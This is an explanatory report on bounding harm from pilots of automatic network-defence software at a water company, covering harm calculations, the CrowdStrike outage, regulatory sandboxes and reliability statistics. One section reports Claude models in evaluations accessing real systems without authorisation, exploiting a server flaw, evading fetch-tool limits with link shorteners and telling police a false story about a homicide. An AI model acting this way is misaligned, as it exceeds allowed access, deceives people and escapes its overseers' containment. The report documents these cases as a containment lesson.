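Bounding the consequences means working out, before the pilot starts, the worst that a failure could do. The wiki guide advises keeping interventions "small, local & recoverable". For the water company, the obvious limit is the number of stations. Giving the new software no password or network route to the other 190 stations is safer than setting the limit inside the software, where a fault could change it.

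Detection is difficult in this case because cutting a station's remote connection also stops the control room from monitoring the station. Staff would know within minutes that the link was down, but not whether the pumps were still running. They would need a separate alarm, such as a tank-level sensor that sends text messages over the mobile network.

The time available to reverse a failure depends on how much water is in the tanks. If a tank holds enough water for four hours, a crew that needs six hours to reconnect the station is too slow, however quickly the supplier can withdraw its software. Some harms, such as illness from contaminated water, cannot be reversed, so the company should keep software that could alter chemical dosing out of a pilot of this kind.

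The fallback has to be diverse in the same sense as the backup at the Limerick nuclear plant. Ahern borrowed a similar idea, "response diversity", from ecology, where several species may do the same job but react differently to drought or disease, so if one fails, others carry on. The water company's local controllers offer this kind of diversity because they are older and follow fixed rules. They would lose much of it if the company installed the new software on them, since one crash could then disable both the defence and its fallback. The company should test local control by disconnecting each pilot station itself before it lets the software do so.

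Staff can learn from a failure only if they can find its cause. They need records of the traffic that triggered each disconnection, stored where a fault at the station won't destroy them, and a written prediction to compare with those records. Jones and colleagues warned that a lesson can go out of date as a system changes, which is a reason to repeat the planned disconnections throughout the pilot. A long run without failures also carries a risk. Clark, Jones and Holling (1979) argued in *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* that past success can make an institution too inflexible to respond when conditions change.

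The reason to accept any harm from a pilot is to learn from it, even though learning does not reduce the harm from the failure itself. A pilot should therefore not go ahead if it could fail without anyone finding out why.

### A limit on the harm

The company can turn the conditions on scale, detection and reversal into a simple calculation:

*harm* ≤ *N* × *h* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of stations exposed, *h* is the most harm one station's failure can do in an hour, and *T* is the number of hours from the start of the failure until the last station is working normally again. *T* includes the time it takes to notice the failure.

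Suppose each station supplies 1,000 homes and the worst failure stops the pumps. The alarm is immediate, and each of the company's five crews takes three hours to reach a station and restart it. With ten stations in the pilot, each crew has to visit two, so *T* is six hours. The harm is at most 10 × 1,000 × 6, or 60,000 home-hours without water.

Stored water reduces this. If the tanks hold four hours of demand, no home loses its supply until the fifth hour, and the limit falls to 10 × 1,000 × 2, or 20,000 home-hours. The actual harm would be about half that, because the crews would restart the first five stations before their tanks emptied. With ten crews on standby, every station would be working again within three hours and no home would lose water.

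If the same failure hit all 200 stations, five crews would need 120 hours. Before allowing for stored water, the limit would be 24 million home-hours, 400 times the pilot's limit, with only 20 times as many stations. With a fixed number of crews, the limit grows with the square of the number of stations, because more stations fail and the last ones wait longer for help.

The calculation does not require an estimate of how likely a failure is, which is useful for new software that has no record to estimate from. But because it leaves out likelihood, it cannot show that the pilot is worthwhile. It gives the regulator a worst case to accept or refuse, and gives the company a reason to pay for more crews.

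### When the limit does not hold

The limit is only as good as the three numbers in it, and each can be wrong.

*N* has to include every station that the software or its updates can reach, even those where the software is switched off. To save a second round of visits, for example, the company might install the new program on the network equipment at all 200 stations but switch it on at only ten. A faulty update could then crash the equipment at all 200. A fault confined to the ten pilot stations would not make *N* too small, since the calculation already assumes that all ten fail together. But an estimate of *T* based on ordinary call-outs would be too low, because on those a crew has only one station to restart.

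Harm begins sooner when the tanks are low. If a hot week leaves them with one hour of water instead of four, homes could be without water for up to five hours rather than two, and the limit rises from 20,000 to 50,000 home-hours. The harm per hour may also increase the longer an interruption lasts, for example when a care home uses up its bottled water. The company could restrict the software to raising an alarm whenever the tanks would run out before crews could respond, but the automatic defence would then be off when the stations were most vulnerable to a real attack.

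An attacker who knows about the software can trigger it by sending traffic that looks like an intrusion. Low tanks, a busy night for the crews and a mass disconnection would rarely coincide by chance, but an attacker can wait for the first two and cause the third. The attacker can also trigger the software again each time a crew restores a connection, in which case *T* has no upper limit. One remedy is to cap how many times the software may disconnect a station before a person has to review the case. This restores a limit on the harm from false actions, but it lets an attacker use up the allowance with decoys before the real intrusion.

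### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a security update from the American company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide computer outage. The update was for Falcon, the company's software for detecting attacks on individual computers. More than eight million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one part of the program expecting 21 inputs when another part supplied only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed because the tests and the first detection rules CrowdStrike released accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. A new rule released on 19 July required that value, so the program tried to read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. The faulty rule used ordinary pattern-matching and was separate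 from Falcon's machine-learning models.

CrowdStrike had released four earlier rules of the same type in March and April without trouble, and its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those successes among the reasons the company had trusted the new rules. But none of the four had used the 21st input, so their releases had not tested it. Statistics can help determine how many trouble-free days a pilot needs, but no number of days will reveal a fault in a function that nobody uses during the pilot.

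The company was already more careful with new versions of the main Falcon program, releasing them first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released detection rules faster so that Falcon could respond quickly to new threats, and customers had no comparable control over them. An organisation that had delayed every new version of Falcon could still receive the faulty rule within minutes of its release.

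CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. About 99% of Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. For the slowest computers, *T* in the harm limit was therefore measured in days rather than minutes.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike adopted staged release for detection rules too. In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a small group of machines, often called a canary group, and watches for problems before extending it to successively larger groups. If a problem appears, the supplier withdraws the update from the few machines affected. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over where and when they receive new rules.

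A canary group would very probably have caught the July fault, because affected computers crashed the next time Windows sent them a common type of internal message. Staging is less effective against a fault that appears only under rare conditions, such as the end of a leap year. It also delays protection, leaving the last group to receive a new rule exposed to the threat for longest.

The water company should therefore ask its supplier whether any kind of update can bypass the pilot stations and go straight to the rest. New detection rules are the most likely to do so, because the supplier has good reason to send them quickly.

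### AI tests that reached real websites

CrowdStrike knew that its update would reach customers' computers, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, found that some of its tests had affected outside organisations that were not meant to be involved. In July 2026 it disclosed that several models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cyber security testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

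Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes further cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching the description.

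Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Containment failed in two different ways in these cases. In July the barrier that the testers relied on was missing, while in the link-shortening cases the model could get around it. A calculation of possible harm based on the intended test environment would have been wrong in both situations, because any website the model could reach was exposed.

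The water company's software is far simpler than Claude and would not look for ways around its limits, but an intruder who took control of it might. The company should enforce the ten-station limit with equipment that the software cannot reconfigure, and then test the limit by trying to send a disconnection command to an eleventh station. Anthropic's experience suggests running this test before the pilot begins and again after any change to the network, because a contractor can reopen a connection without realising why it was closed.

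### Who bears the risk

A pilot can meet all five conditions and still be unfair to the people it affects. Kim and colleagues named their "infrastructure trolley problem" after a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway tram from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the infrastructure version, planners help some areas adapt to climate change in ways that disadvantage others, for instance by putting the catchment zone that protects a town on somebody's land.

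Households supplied by the ten pilot stations face the risk of mistaken disconnections, while customers of all 200 stations benefit from the lessons. The harm limit can make this imbalance worse. The easiest way to keep the measured harm low is to choose the stations that supply the fewest homes, which are likely to be in remote villages where help takes longest to arrive. The limit also counts an hour without water as the same harm for everyone, although it is much more dangerous for someone on home dialysis. Kim and colleagues warned in 2022 that planned failures may leave people who are less able to cope more vulnerable if planners fail to include them.

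In return, the pilot households are the first to receive the new defence. If a real attack came during the pilot, the other 190 stations might fare worse. Whether the pilot helps or harms these households overall depends on how often the software is wrong and how often attackers strike, and the company does not yet know either. The possible benefit weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the company made the choice on the households' behalf.

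The most natural reply is to ask for consent, but this is difficult with a shared service. A station supplies every home in its area or none, so a single refusal would either stop the pilot or be overruled. Kim and colleagues say that the people affected must be informed and consulted, but accept that it is hard to reach everyone in a large and diverse city. Attackers could also use a public list of pilot stations to find where to test the software. The company might therefore have to consult local councils and customer representatives in confidence, which would fall short of consent.

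Compensation is more practical. In an earlier draft of the 2022 paper, Kim and colleagues listed it among the arrangements that safe-to-fail infrastructure may require. The company could pay every affected household automatically, without requiring a claim, and use the harm limit to calculate how much to set aside. At £5 per home-hour, 20,000 home-hours would cost £100,000. But money is a poor remedy for serious illness, so compensation cannot justify including homes where losing water would be dangerous.

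Careful site selection can prevent some of the harm for which people would otherwise need compensation. The company could exclude stations that supply hospitals or people with urgent medical needs, and favor stations with large tanks and a crew nearby. It could then draw lots among the remaining stations and move the pilot after a few months, so that the same villages do not always go first. Selecting sites this way weakens the evidence, because software that works at the easiest stations may not work at the hardest. Before any later stage that included the harder stations, the company would need to arrange extra crews and emergency water supplies.

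These measures do not settle who is responsible if the pilot goes wrong. Kim and colleagues found that safe-to-fail planning spreads responsibility among experts and the people they consult, which can hamper recovery if those groups do not work together. The water company should keep responsibility for the pilot even after consulting the villages. It should name one manager who has the authority to stop the pilot at any hour and who will answer to the regulator for any delay in stopping it.

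## Regulatory sandboxes: how they work and what they have achieved

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator examines an innovation, or allows a trial of it, under agreed limits and sometimes with relaxed rules. It involves the regulator early. If the water company designed its pilot alone and took the results to its regulators afterwards, it might learn too late that they wanted different evidence.

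The term "sandbox" comes from computing, where it means an isolated space for running untested code. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applied the term to regulation in 2016, when it opened a sandbox for financial firms. Selected firms tried new products on a limited number of real customers for a few months. The FCA could grant a restricted authorisation, waive one of its own rules, or promise not to take enforcement action if the firm kept to the agreed terms. More than fifty countries later introduced sandboxes for finance, and regulators of energy, aviation and nuclear power borrowed the idea.

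### Discussion, technical testing and live trials

Regulators now use the word "sandbox" for three activities. The first is structured discussion, in which a regulator and a company work through a proposed use on paper. The second is technical testing, in which engineers run the system on test data, away from live equipment. The third is a live trial, in which the system serves real customers or controls real equipment, and the regulator may relax a rule to allow this.

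Relaxing rules and testing AI need different resources. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, told Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, that identifying rules a regulator can relax is relatively straightforward. Technical testing of AI also requires suitable "digital twins", which are simulations of how real equipment behaves. If the simulation is poor, the AI can pass every test and still fail on the network.

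Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) compares the regulator's four schemes. The water company could not apply to any of them because Ofgem regulates energy, but the last column suggests what the company might learn from an equivalent scheme for water.

| Scheme | What happens | Setting | What the water company might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Reg Lab | A panel of experts discusses a real or hypothetical use of AI | Discussion only | Which parts of its argument a regulator would doubt |
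| AI technical sandbox | Participants test an AI system against agreed criteria | Test environment separate from live systems | How often the software misjudges recorded or simulated traffic |
| Energy Regulation Sandbox | A company runs a trial with some flexibility in the rules | Live market | How stations, crews and customers cope with a disconnection |
| Future Regulation Sandbox (proposed) | Ofgem tries out a possible change to its rulebook | Before formal adoption of the rule | Whether a new rule on automatic disconnection would work |

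A supplier's claim that its product has "been through a sandbox" means little until the buyer knows which kind of sandbox it was, because only the Energy Regulation Sandbox is designed to show how an innovation behaves in the live market.

Ofgem decided in June 2026, after a consultation that drew 32 responses, to run the AI technical sandbox as a twelve-month pilot. It aimed to open applications in late autumn 2026 and start the first tests in early 2027. No public notice of the opening had appeared by early December 2026, so the sandbox's opening is unconfirmed. There will be no test results for some time, and Ofgem expects to publish its lessons only at the end of 2027.

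The design leaves some of the hardest questions for later. Respondents wanted Ofgem to test AI within whole workflows, because a model's accuracy is little guide to what staff will do with its output. A sandbox without live systems can only imitate those workflows. In its response, *AI technical sandbox* (2026), the energy trade association Energy UK criticised the aims as too broad and asked for a narrow focus. Ofgem kept the design broadly as proposed, but it will begin with a small number of uses and consider whether applicants can define success in advance.

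#### Findings from the AI Reg Lab

The AI Reg Lab has a longer record. Ofgem describes it as a "table-top exercise", and has published findings from three rounds.

The first round covered two hypothetical uses: a customer-service chatbot that would identify vulnerable people and a machine-learning tool for planning infrastructure. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025), participants wanted audit trails and "kill-switches", and they worried that the chatbot might misclassify vulnerable people. They also asked whether customers had consented to the use of smart-meter data.

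In February 2026 the panel considered a case closer to operational technology. An energy company wanted a generative AI system to organise its old equipment records and fill the gaps, partly with synthetic data. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), published in April, reports concern that such data could introduce safety-critical errors or create misplaced confidence. If the system infers the rating of a switch and the result looks like a surveyed record, an engineer may rely on it years later. The participants therefore wanted the system to label its inferences and log every change. They also noted that experienced staff carry essential knowledge in their heads. Those staff are often the only people who could spot a wrong inference.

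The July 2026 round dealt with AI that helps companies decide where to invest. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), participants agreed that people should make these decisions with support from AI, and that nobody should base a major investment on a recommendation they cannot explain or challenge.

This advice is sensible but general, and Ofgem attributes it to the participants without adopting it as policy. Most of the uses with specific findings also involved slow decisions, such as investment plans, which a board has months to question. Software that isolates a pumping station has to act before an intruder does, which makes it much harder to apply the principle that people should make the decision, unless that principle means that people decide beforehand what the software may do.

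### Two nuclear sandboxes

Two British nuclear sandboxes show in more detail how structured discussion works. ONR and the Environment Agency ran the first in 2023 and described it as the world's first regulatory sandbox in the nuclear industry. Their final report is *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*.

#### The 2023 pilot

The idea arose at a meeting of AI experts in March 2022. They thought examining particular uses of AI would achieve more than discussing it in general, so they proposed several uses, scored them and chose two. The money came from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a government scheme whose £12 million round supported projects by many regulators. An industry forum paid separately for Adelard to draft mock safety cases and run the workshops.

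The regulators had planned three increasingly detailed workshops, but dropped this plan when they realised that a serious problem might not emerge until the end. Instead, they held a "sprint" workshop on the whole of each mock case to pick out the four hardest topics, then "deep dive" workshops to examine those. Sessions worked best with about 15 people. The Civil Aviation Authority, which had run sandboxes for three years, warned the regulators to expect many applications to fail.

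The first use was inspecting the structure of a nuclear plant for defects. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, detect around 90% of them. AI could advise inspectors where to look, or it could decide which places they need not inspect. The second option is riskier because a defect there could go unnoticed. The participants recommended starting with advice and gaining experience on equipment with no safety significance.

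The second use was a robotic glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling highly radioactive material. AI might stop a human operator from making the robot arms hit something, or it might move the arms itself while a person supervised remotely. The key engineering change the participants identified for the autonomous version was to build an enclosure that could withstand any force the arms might exert in a fault. The safety argument would then depend mainly on the strength of the walls rather than on the AI.

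This reflected their most important finding, that no one could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. Where a component's failure could have significant consequences, they advised operators to assume it will fail and set its probability of failure to 1.

That is much stricter than the risk argument that American regulators now accept for digital protection systems. In the earlier reactor example, software that failed in one case in 1,000 added a risk of one in ten million per year. Setting the software's failure probability to 1 raises that risk a thousandfold, to one in 10,000 per year. The remaining equipment would have to be a hundred times more reliable to bring it down to one in a million. The AI could still make the plant cheaper or quicker to run, but the risk argument could not count any safety benefit from it.

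The participants also advised operators to assume that existing training data is inadequate whenever they move an AI system to a new use, unless they can show otherwise. They wanted users to distrust the AI at first, but recognised that people tend to trust technology and that staff might have to justify overruling it.

#### The 2025–26 successor

ONR led a second sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026, with money from the AI Capability Fund, which provided up to £3.6 million across all the regulators taking part. The Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator joined it. The AI uses it examined came from Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station.

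ONR and its partners grouped these into two use cases, inspecting radiographs of welds and characterising nuclear waste. For each, they held two-hour technical workshops and half-day sprints online, then met in person for one-day deep dives. They started from a problem statement and a mock assurance case, and revised both as they went. The companies brought more detail than in 2023 about how they would use the AI, which let the group discuss the evidence more closely.

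The waste case included a system for sludge as well as the sorting of solid items. A camera would film drops of sludge, and the AI would measure how they deformed to estimate how runny the sludge was. Staff would use the estimate to decide how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target was to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three.

If the AI gets each drop right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets at least two of three right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90%. But poor lighting or a dirty lens would affect all three drops, so taking three would offer little protection against those errors. The developers would therefore need to test for shared errors as well as the average error rate.

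During the sandbox, nobody had yet assembled the training data for this system. The developers expected to create it by dropping materials with known properties on a test rig. The group could therefore discuss how to justify the AI before there was a trained model to test.

The second sandbox set numerical targets for detection rates on test images. These targets are consistent with the 2023 finding that nobody can put a reliability figure on AI, because a reliability figure would have to cover future operation, when the lighting, materials and staff may all have changed. The sandbox left developers to justify any claim about reliability based on the test results.

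ONR also discussed using early operation to gather evidence, provided that the system can "fail safely". An operator would begin with strict controls and remove those that experience showed to be unnecessary. This works only if the designers have left room for changes, so ONR advised operators to consider this approach from the start.

If the systems work, the estimated savings are about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new nuclear plant, £100 million to £500 million for the sludge system, and more than £400 million for automatic waste sorting across Britain's decommissioning sites. The sludge and sorting estimates come from Sellafield and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which would benefit.

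#### What the nuclear sandboxes tested

Both nuclear sandboxes tested arguments without operating AI in a plant, so neither produced a record of how such a system performs in service. A company can leave this kind of exercise with a better idea of what evidence it needs, but it still has to collect that evidence.

The regulators said that the 2023 findings were not formal regulatory positions. ONR included a similar disclaimer in the 2026 report and added that its partners had only limited input because time was short. Some outside experts and suppliers were also left out because of the timetable. This is a notable gap because a safety case for AI depends heavily on suppliers' cooperation.

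Both projects reported success, based largely on participants' feedback. ONR plans a more useful check in early 2027, when it will ask its partners how far the proposed systems have advanced. If the systems have not advanced, the sandbox may have improved understanding without achieving its stated aim of speeding up deployment, though delay could have other causes, such as a shortage of money.

### Sandboxes in the EU, Britain and New Zealand

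The ONR sandboxes were voluntary projects with temporary funding. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others, in operation by 2 August 2026. The amendments proposed in November 2025 also affect the sandbox rules, so this date may have changed.

Under the Act, a provider agrees a plan with the national authority, which supervises the work and can stop it if serious risks emerge. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use when demonstrating compliance. The bodies that assess or police AI products must take the report into account favourably. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage to other people. The exit report gives a European sandbox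 more legal weight than ONR's mock cases, which have no formal standing in a later assessment.

The Act also allows providers to test certain high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, in real conditions outside a sandbox. The provider must submit a test plan and register the test. The test can normally last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by another six. Qualified people must oversee the system, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard its outputs. This last requirement is close to the reversibility that a safe-to-fail pilot needs.

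Two of the testing rules suit infrastructure less well. In some countries a test can go ahead if the authority has not replied within 30 days, which is a short time to examine software that might interrupt a water supply. Human participants must also give informed consent. This works when a person agrees to try a product, but it is unclear how the rule would apply to households that share a pumping station.

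In the 2026 King's Speech, the British government announced that it would legislate for the AI Growth Lab, a scheme that would cover the whole economy. According to Ofgem, the lab is expected to let companies test AI in real environments under temporary, targeted changes to the rules, and the results could lead to permanent changes. Ofgem's AI technical sandbox, by contrast, keeps the AI away from live systems and offers no exemption from the rules. A company might use the technical sandbox first and the Growth Lab later, but Ofgem does not guarantee that companies in its sandbox can move on to any other scheme.

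On 25 November 2026 the New Zealand government welcomed the Electricity Authority's decision to launch a sandbox in Queenstown Lakes and Central Otago, where organisations will test electricity products, services and market arrangements with consumers. The government's announcement, *New ‘innovation trial’ to test new electricity regulations* (2026), describes the sandbox as a way to try out changes before deciding whether to alter the rules nationally. It does not list the rules that participants may depart from. Keeping the trial to one region limits the number of customers a failure can affect, but a tariff that works in a mountain resort area may not work in a large city such as Auckland.

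### Evidence from finance and energy

The best-known statistical study of a regulatory sandbox is from finance. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2024) examined firms that entered the FCA's sandbox. They found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its probability of raising any capital by 50%, relative to firms that did not enter. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

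A simple comparison of accepted and rejected firms would have been misleading, because the FCA chose whom to admit, and regulators and investors both prefer firms with a clear plan and competent managers. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) says that the regulator accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied in the first year.

This bias could make a sandbox that has no effect appear to more than double firms' chances of raising money. Suppose there are 100 applicants, of which 30 are strong firms with a 60% chance of finding investors and 70 are weak firms with a 20% chance. The regulator judges applicants well, so 24 of the 30 firms it admits are strong. About 52% of the admitted firms would then raise money, compared with 23% of the rejected ones.

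Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing funding before and after entry for groups of firms that entered at different times. This accounts for lasting differences between firms better than a single comparison does, but it is less effective against differences in timing, such as when firms tend to apply just as they are ready to seek investment. The result is still fairly good evidence that a sandbox can help firms raise money.

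Investment in sandbox firms does not show that their products are safe. Investors care about their return, which depends on demand and costs as well as the chance of an accident. A risky product can still be a good investment if most of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Investors may also fund a product long before enough people have used it to reveal its faults. A study of safety would have to count failures, near misses and the people affected, and continue after the trial had ended. For a water company, it would also have to include attacks that the software missed, which are difficult to count.

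Selection can distort results on safety too. If the operators that apply have the newest equipment and best-trained staff, a lack of accidents in the sandbox may be due more to those advantages than to the software. The FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group went on towards a wider launch. That figure excludes firms that the FCA turned away and those that never finished testing, so it isn't a success rate for innovations in general.

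#### Energy sandboxes

Evidence on energy sandboxes is thinner and consists mostly of records of who took part and what obstacles they faced. Ofgem opened its first sandbox for live trials in 2017. It received more than 60 expressions of interest in the first two rounds and granted seven sandboxes. One trial involved residents of a London housing block trading solar electricity with one another.

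Ofgem's *Insights from running the regulatory sandbox* (2018) reported that many innovators did not need a rule relaxed. Some had misunderstood the rules and needed only advice, because they could go ahead without permission. A company that received helpful advice and left would count as a rejection, so the low number of sandboxes is a poor measure of the scheme's value. Other innovators faced obstacles in industry codes or technical systems that Ofgem could not simply waive, and Ofgem expanded the scheme in 2020 to cover more of these.

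The Netherlands ran a more ambitious experiment between 2015 and 2018, letting energy cooperatives and homeowners' associations apply for exemptions from the electricity law so that they could supply power to their members and set their own network tariffs. The scheme had room for up to twenty projects a year but approved fewer than twenty in total. Esther van der Waal, Alexandra Das and Tineke van der Schoor (2020), in *Participatory Experimentation with Energy Law*, studied four approved projects through interviews and documents. They concluded that such groups needed more money, expert help and incentives, and better cooperation with local grid operators.

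Four projects are too few to establish how often such trials succeed, but the interviews show why an exemption may not be enough. A cooperative allowed to set a new tariff still has to persuade a grid company to support it and find someone to do the billing. Similarly, permission to disconnect its own stations would be of little use to the water company unless a supplier were willing to share test data and crews were willing to work at night.

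Neither the British nor the Dutch evidence measures whether innovation in a sandbox was safer than innovation outside one. Most of the projects concerned tariffs and trading, where a refund can usually correct a mistake, so they provide little guidance on software that controls pumps or switches.

### Objections to sandboxes

Critics often complain that sandboxes favour the firms that regulators choose. Participants get expert attention and learn early what the regulator wants to see, while their competitors wait for a summary. In Ofgem's AI technical sandbox, the lead applicant must be a licensed energy company, a market participant or an operator of essential services. Several respondents argued that this would hold back technology start-ups, which can join only as partners.

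Ofgem kept the restriction because it wants someone accountable for each test. Ofgem's *AI Technical Sandbox* (2026), the original consultation, offers other protections, including free participation, a legal agreement against unfair commercial advantage, and publication of what participants learn. Publication is probably the most valuable of these to competitors, but its value depends on how much detail is included. The AI Reg Lab summaries are anonymous and general enough to protect confidential information, and a rival would learn little from them that it could not have guessed.

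Sandboxes can also lend a product credibility that it has not earned. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call this "riskwashing", meaning that a regulator's involvement makes a risky product look safer than it is. The study by Cornelli and colleagues provides some support for this concern. They attribute part of the increase in funding to investors being less uncertain about firms that had entered the sandbox, which suggests that investors treat admission as a sign of quality. This may be reasonable if the regulator has checked a firm's competence, but it becomes a problem when buyers take admission as a judgement on safety.

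Regulators usually rely on a disclaimer to prevent sandbox participation from being mistaken for approval. Ofgem (2025) said that acceptance into its technical sandbox would not amount to approval or endorsement, and promised to communicate this clearly. Disclaimers help people who read official documents carefully, but the people most likely to be misled are those who don't. A regulator could go further by requiring participants to state, in any publicity, what kind of sandbox they entered and whether the system ever ran on live equipment.

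The concern about regulators getting too close to industry is harder to answer. People who spend months helping a company build an argument may find it difficult to reject later. ONR's second sandbox explicitly aimed to accelerate the use of AI, and ONR listed regulators' increased confidence in the companies' approaches as one of its benefits. Mock cases for two applications, one of which included a system with no training data yet, are a limited basis for that confidence.

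ONR's main protection is that a separate team will assess any real application. This keeps inspectors from judging work they helped to shape, although the two teams would still share an organisation and its reputation for supporting innovation. But regulators who never discuss new technology with its developers may not understand it well enough to challenge them, and ONR says both sides need people who know both AI and nuclear operations. The sensible compromise is to let regulators explain what evidence they would want without telling the company that it has supplied enough.

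Sandboxes take a great deal of staff time. ONR's second project involved four regulators, ten partner organisations, and lawyers, project managers and communications staff to examine two use cases. Ross Buckley and colleagues (2020), in *Building FinTech Ecosystems*, argue that many of the benefits credited to financial sandboxes come from "innovation hubs", where regulators answer firms' questions. They would put most of the money into hubs and add a sandbox only where it was needed. Ofgem's experience with energy companies that needed advice rather than an exemption supports their argument.

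ONR accepts that its sandboxes need dedicated funding, and that competing for government grants makes it hard to run them when the industry needs them. It is considering a lighter service in which fewer people would test an idea early for fundamental flaws. This would suit the water company, whose first question is whether any regulator would accept automatic disconnection at all. Companies could also run their own sandboxes and invite regulators to discuss particular points. ONR has also suggested that industry could pay for sandboxes and agree the priorities. That would save public money, but the companies most interested in a favourable answer would be paying for the discussion and choosing its subject.

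## How much a trouble-free pilot proves

Suppose the water company runs its software at ten stations for 180 days, a total of 1,800 station-days, without a mistaken disconnection. Software that would make one such mistake every two weeks across all 200 stations would still pass this pilot more often than not.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability of a false action at one station on one day. If the station-days are independent trials, the probability of completing *n* of them without a false action is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high values of *p*. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have produced the record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

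(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. For 1,800 station-days without a false action, the bound is about one false action per 600 station-days. The full network accumulates 600 station-days every three days, so the company cannot rule out a false action every three days once the software runs everywhere.

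The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot is too short to show it. The pilot can expose very bad software but can hardly distinguish good software from mediocre. Software that would cause one false action a year across the network has a 98% chance of completing the pilot without one. The chance is still 78% at ten false actions a year, and it falls to 8% at about a hundred.

To show that the whole network would have fewer than one false action a year, the company would need 219,000 trouble-free station-days, which would take three years with all 200 stations or 60 years with ten. A limit of one a month is more practical because 50 stations could provide the required 18,250 station-days in a year. That limit may also be good enough if a wrongly disconnected station keeps pumping under local control.

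A single false action during the pilot would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or one per 380 station-days. The company will be tempted to keep the lower figure by excusing the false action, perhaps because a contractor broke the rules. It should therefore write down what counts as a false action before the pilot starts.

### The limits of reliability testing

Two papers from 1993 set out how little failure-free testing can prove about very reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. They showed that for an observer with no prior opinion, after a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time *t* is

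*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of running as long again without a false action is therefore one half. For the water company, that is another 1,800 station-days, which 200 stations complete in nine days. Judging by the pilot alone, the company should expect an even chance of a false action within nine days of switching the software on everywhere.

Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter targets, such as a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for airliner equipment. An observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or more than 100,000 years of operation, to give even odds that the next billion would be too. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have roughly a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

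Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies tested at once would take 114 years.

Both papers also examined possible shortcuts, such as fixing every fault that testing reveals and extrapolating the improvement. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini described, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose only 3.6-fold. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

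A supplier's good record helps less than buyers might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a supplier's last *n* products all met their targets and the buyer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the chance is 90%.

Another shortcut is to have several teams write separate programs and rely on the programs not to fail together. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. They could actually do so once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli cited an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence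 would predict. If the water company bought a second detection program to check the first, it could not simply multiply their error rates to estimate how often both would fail.

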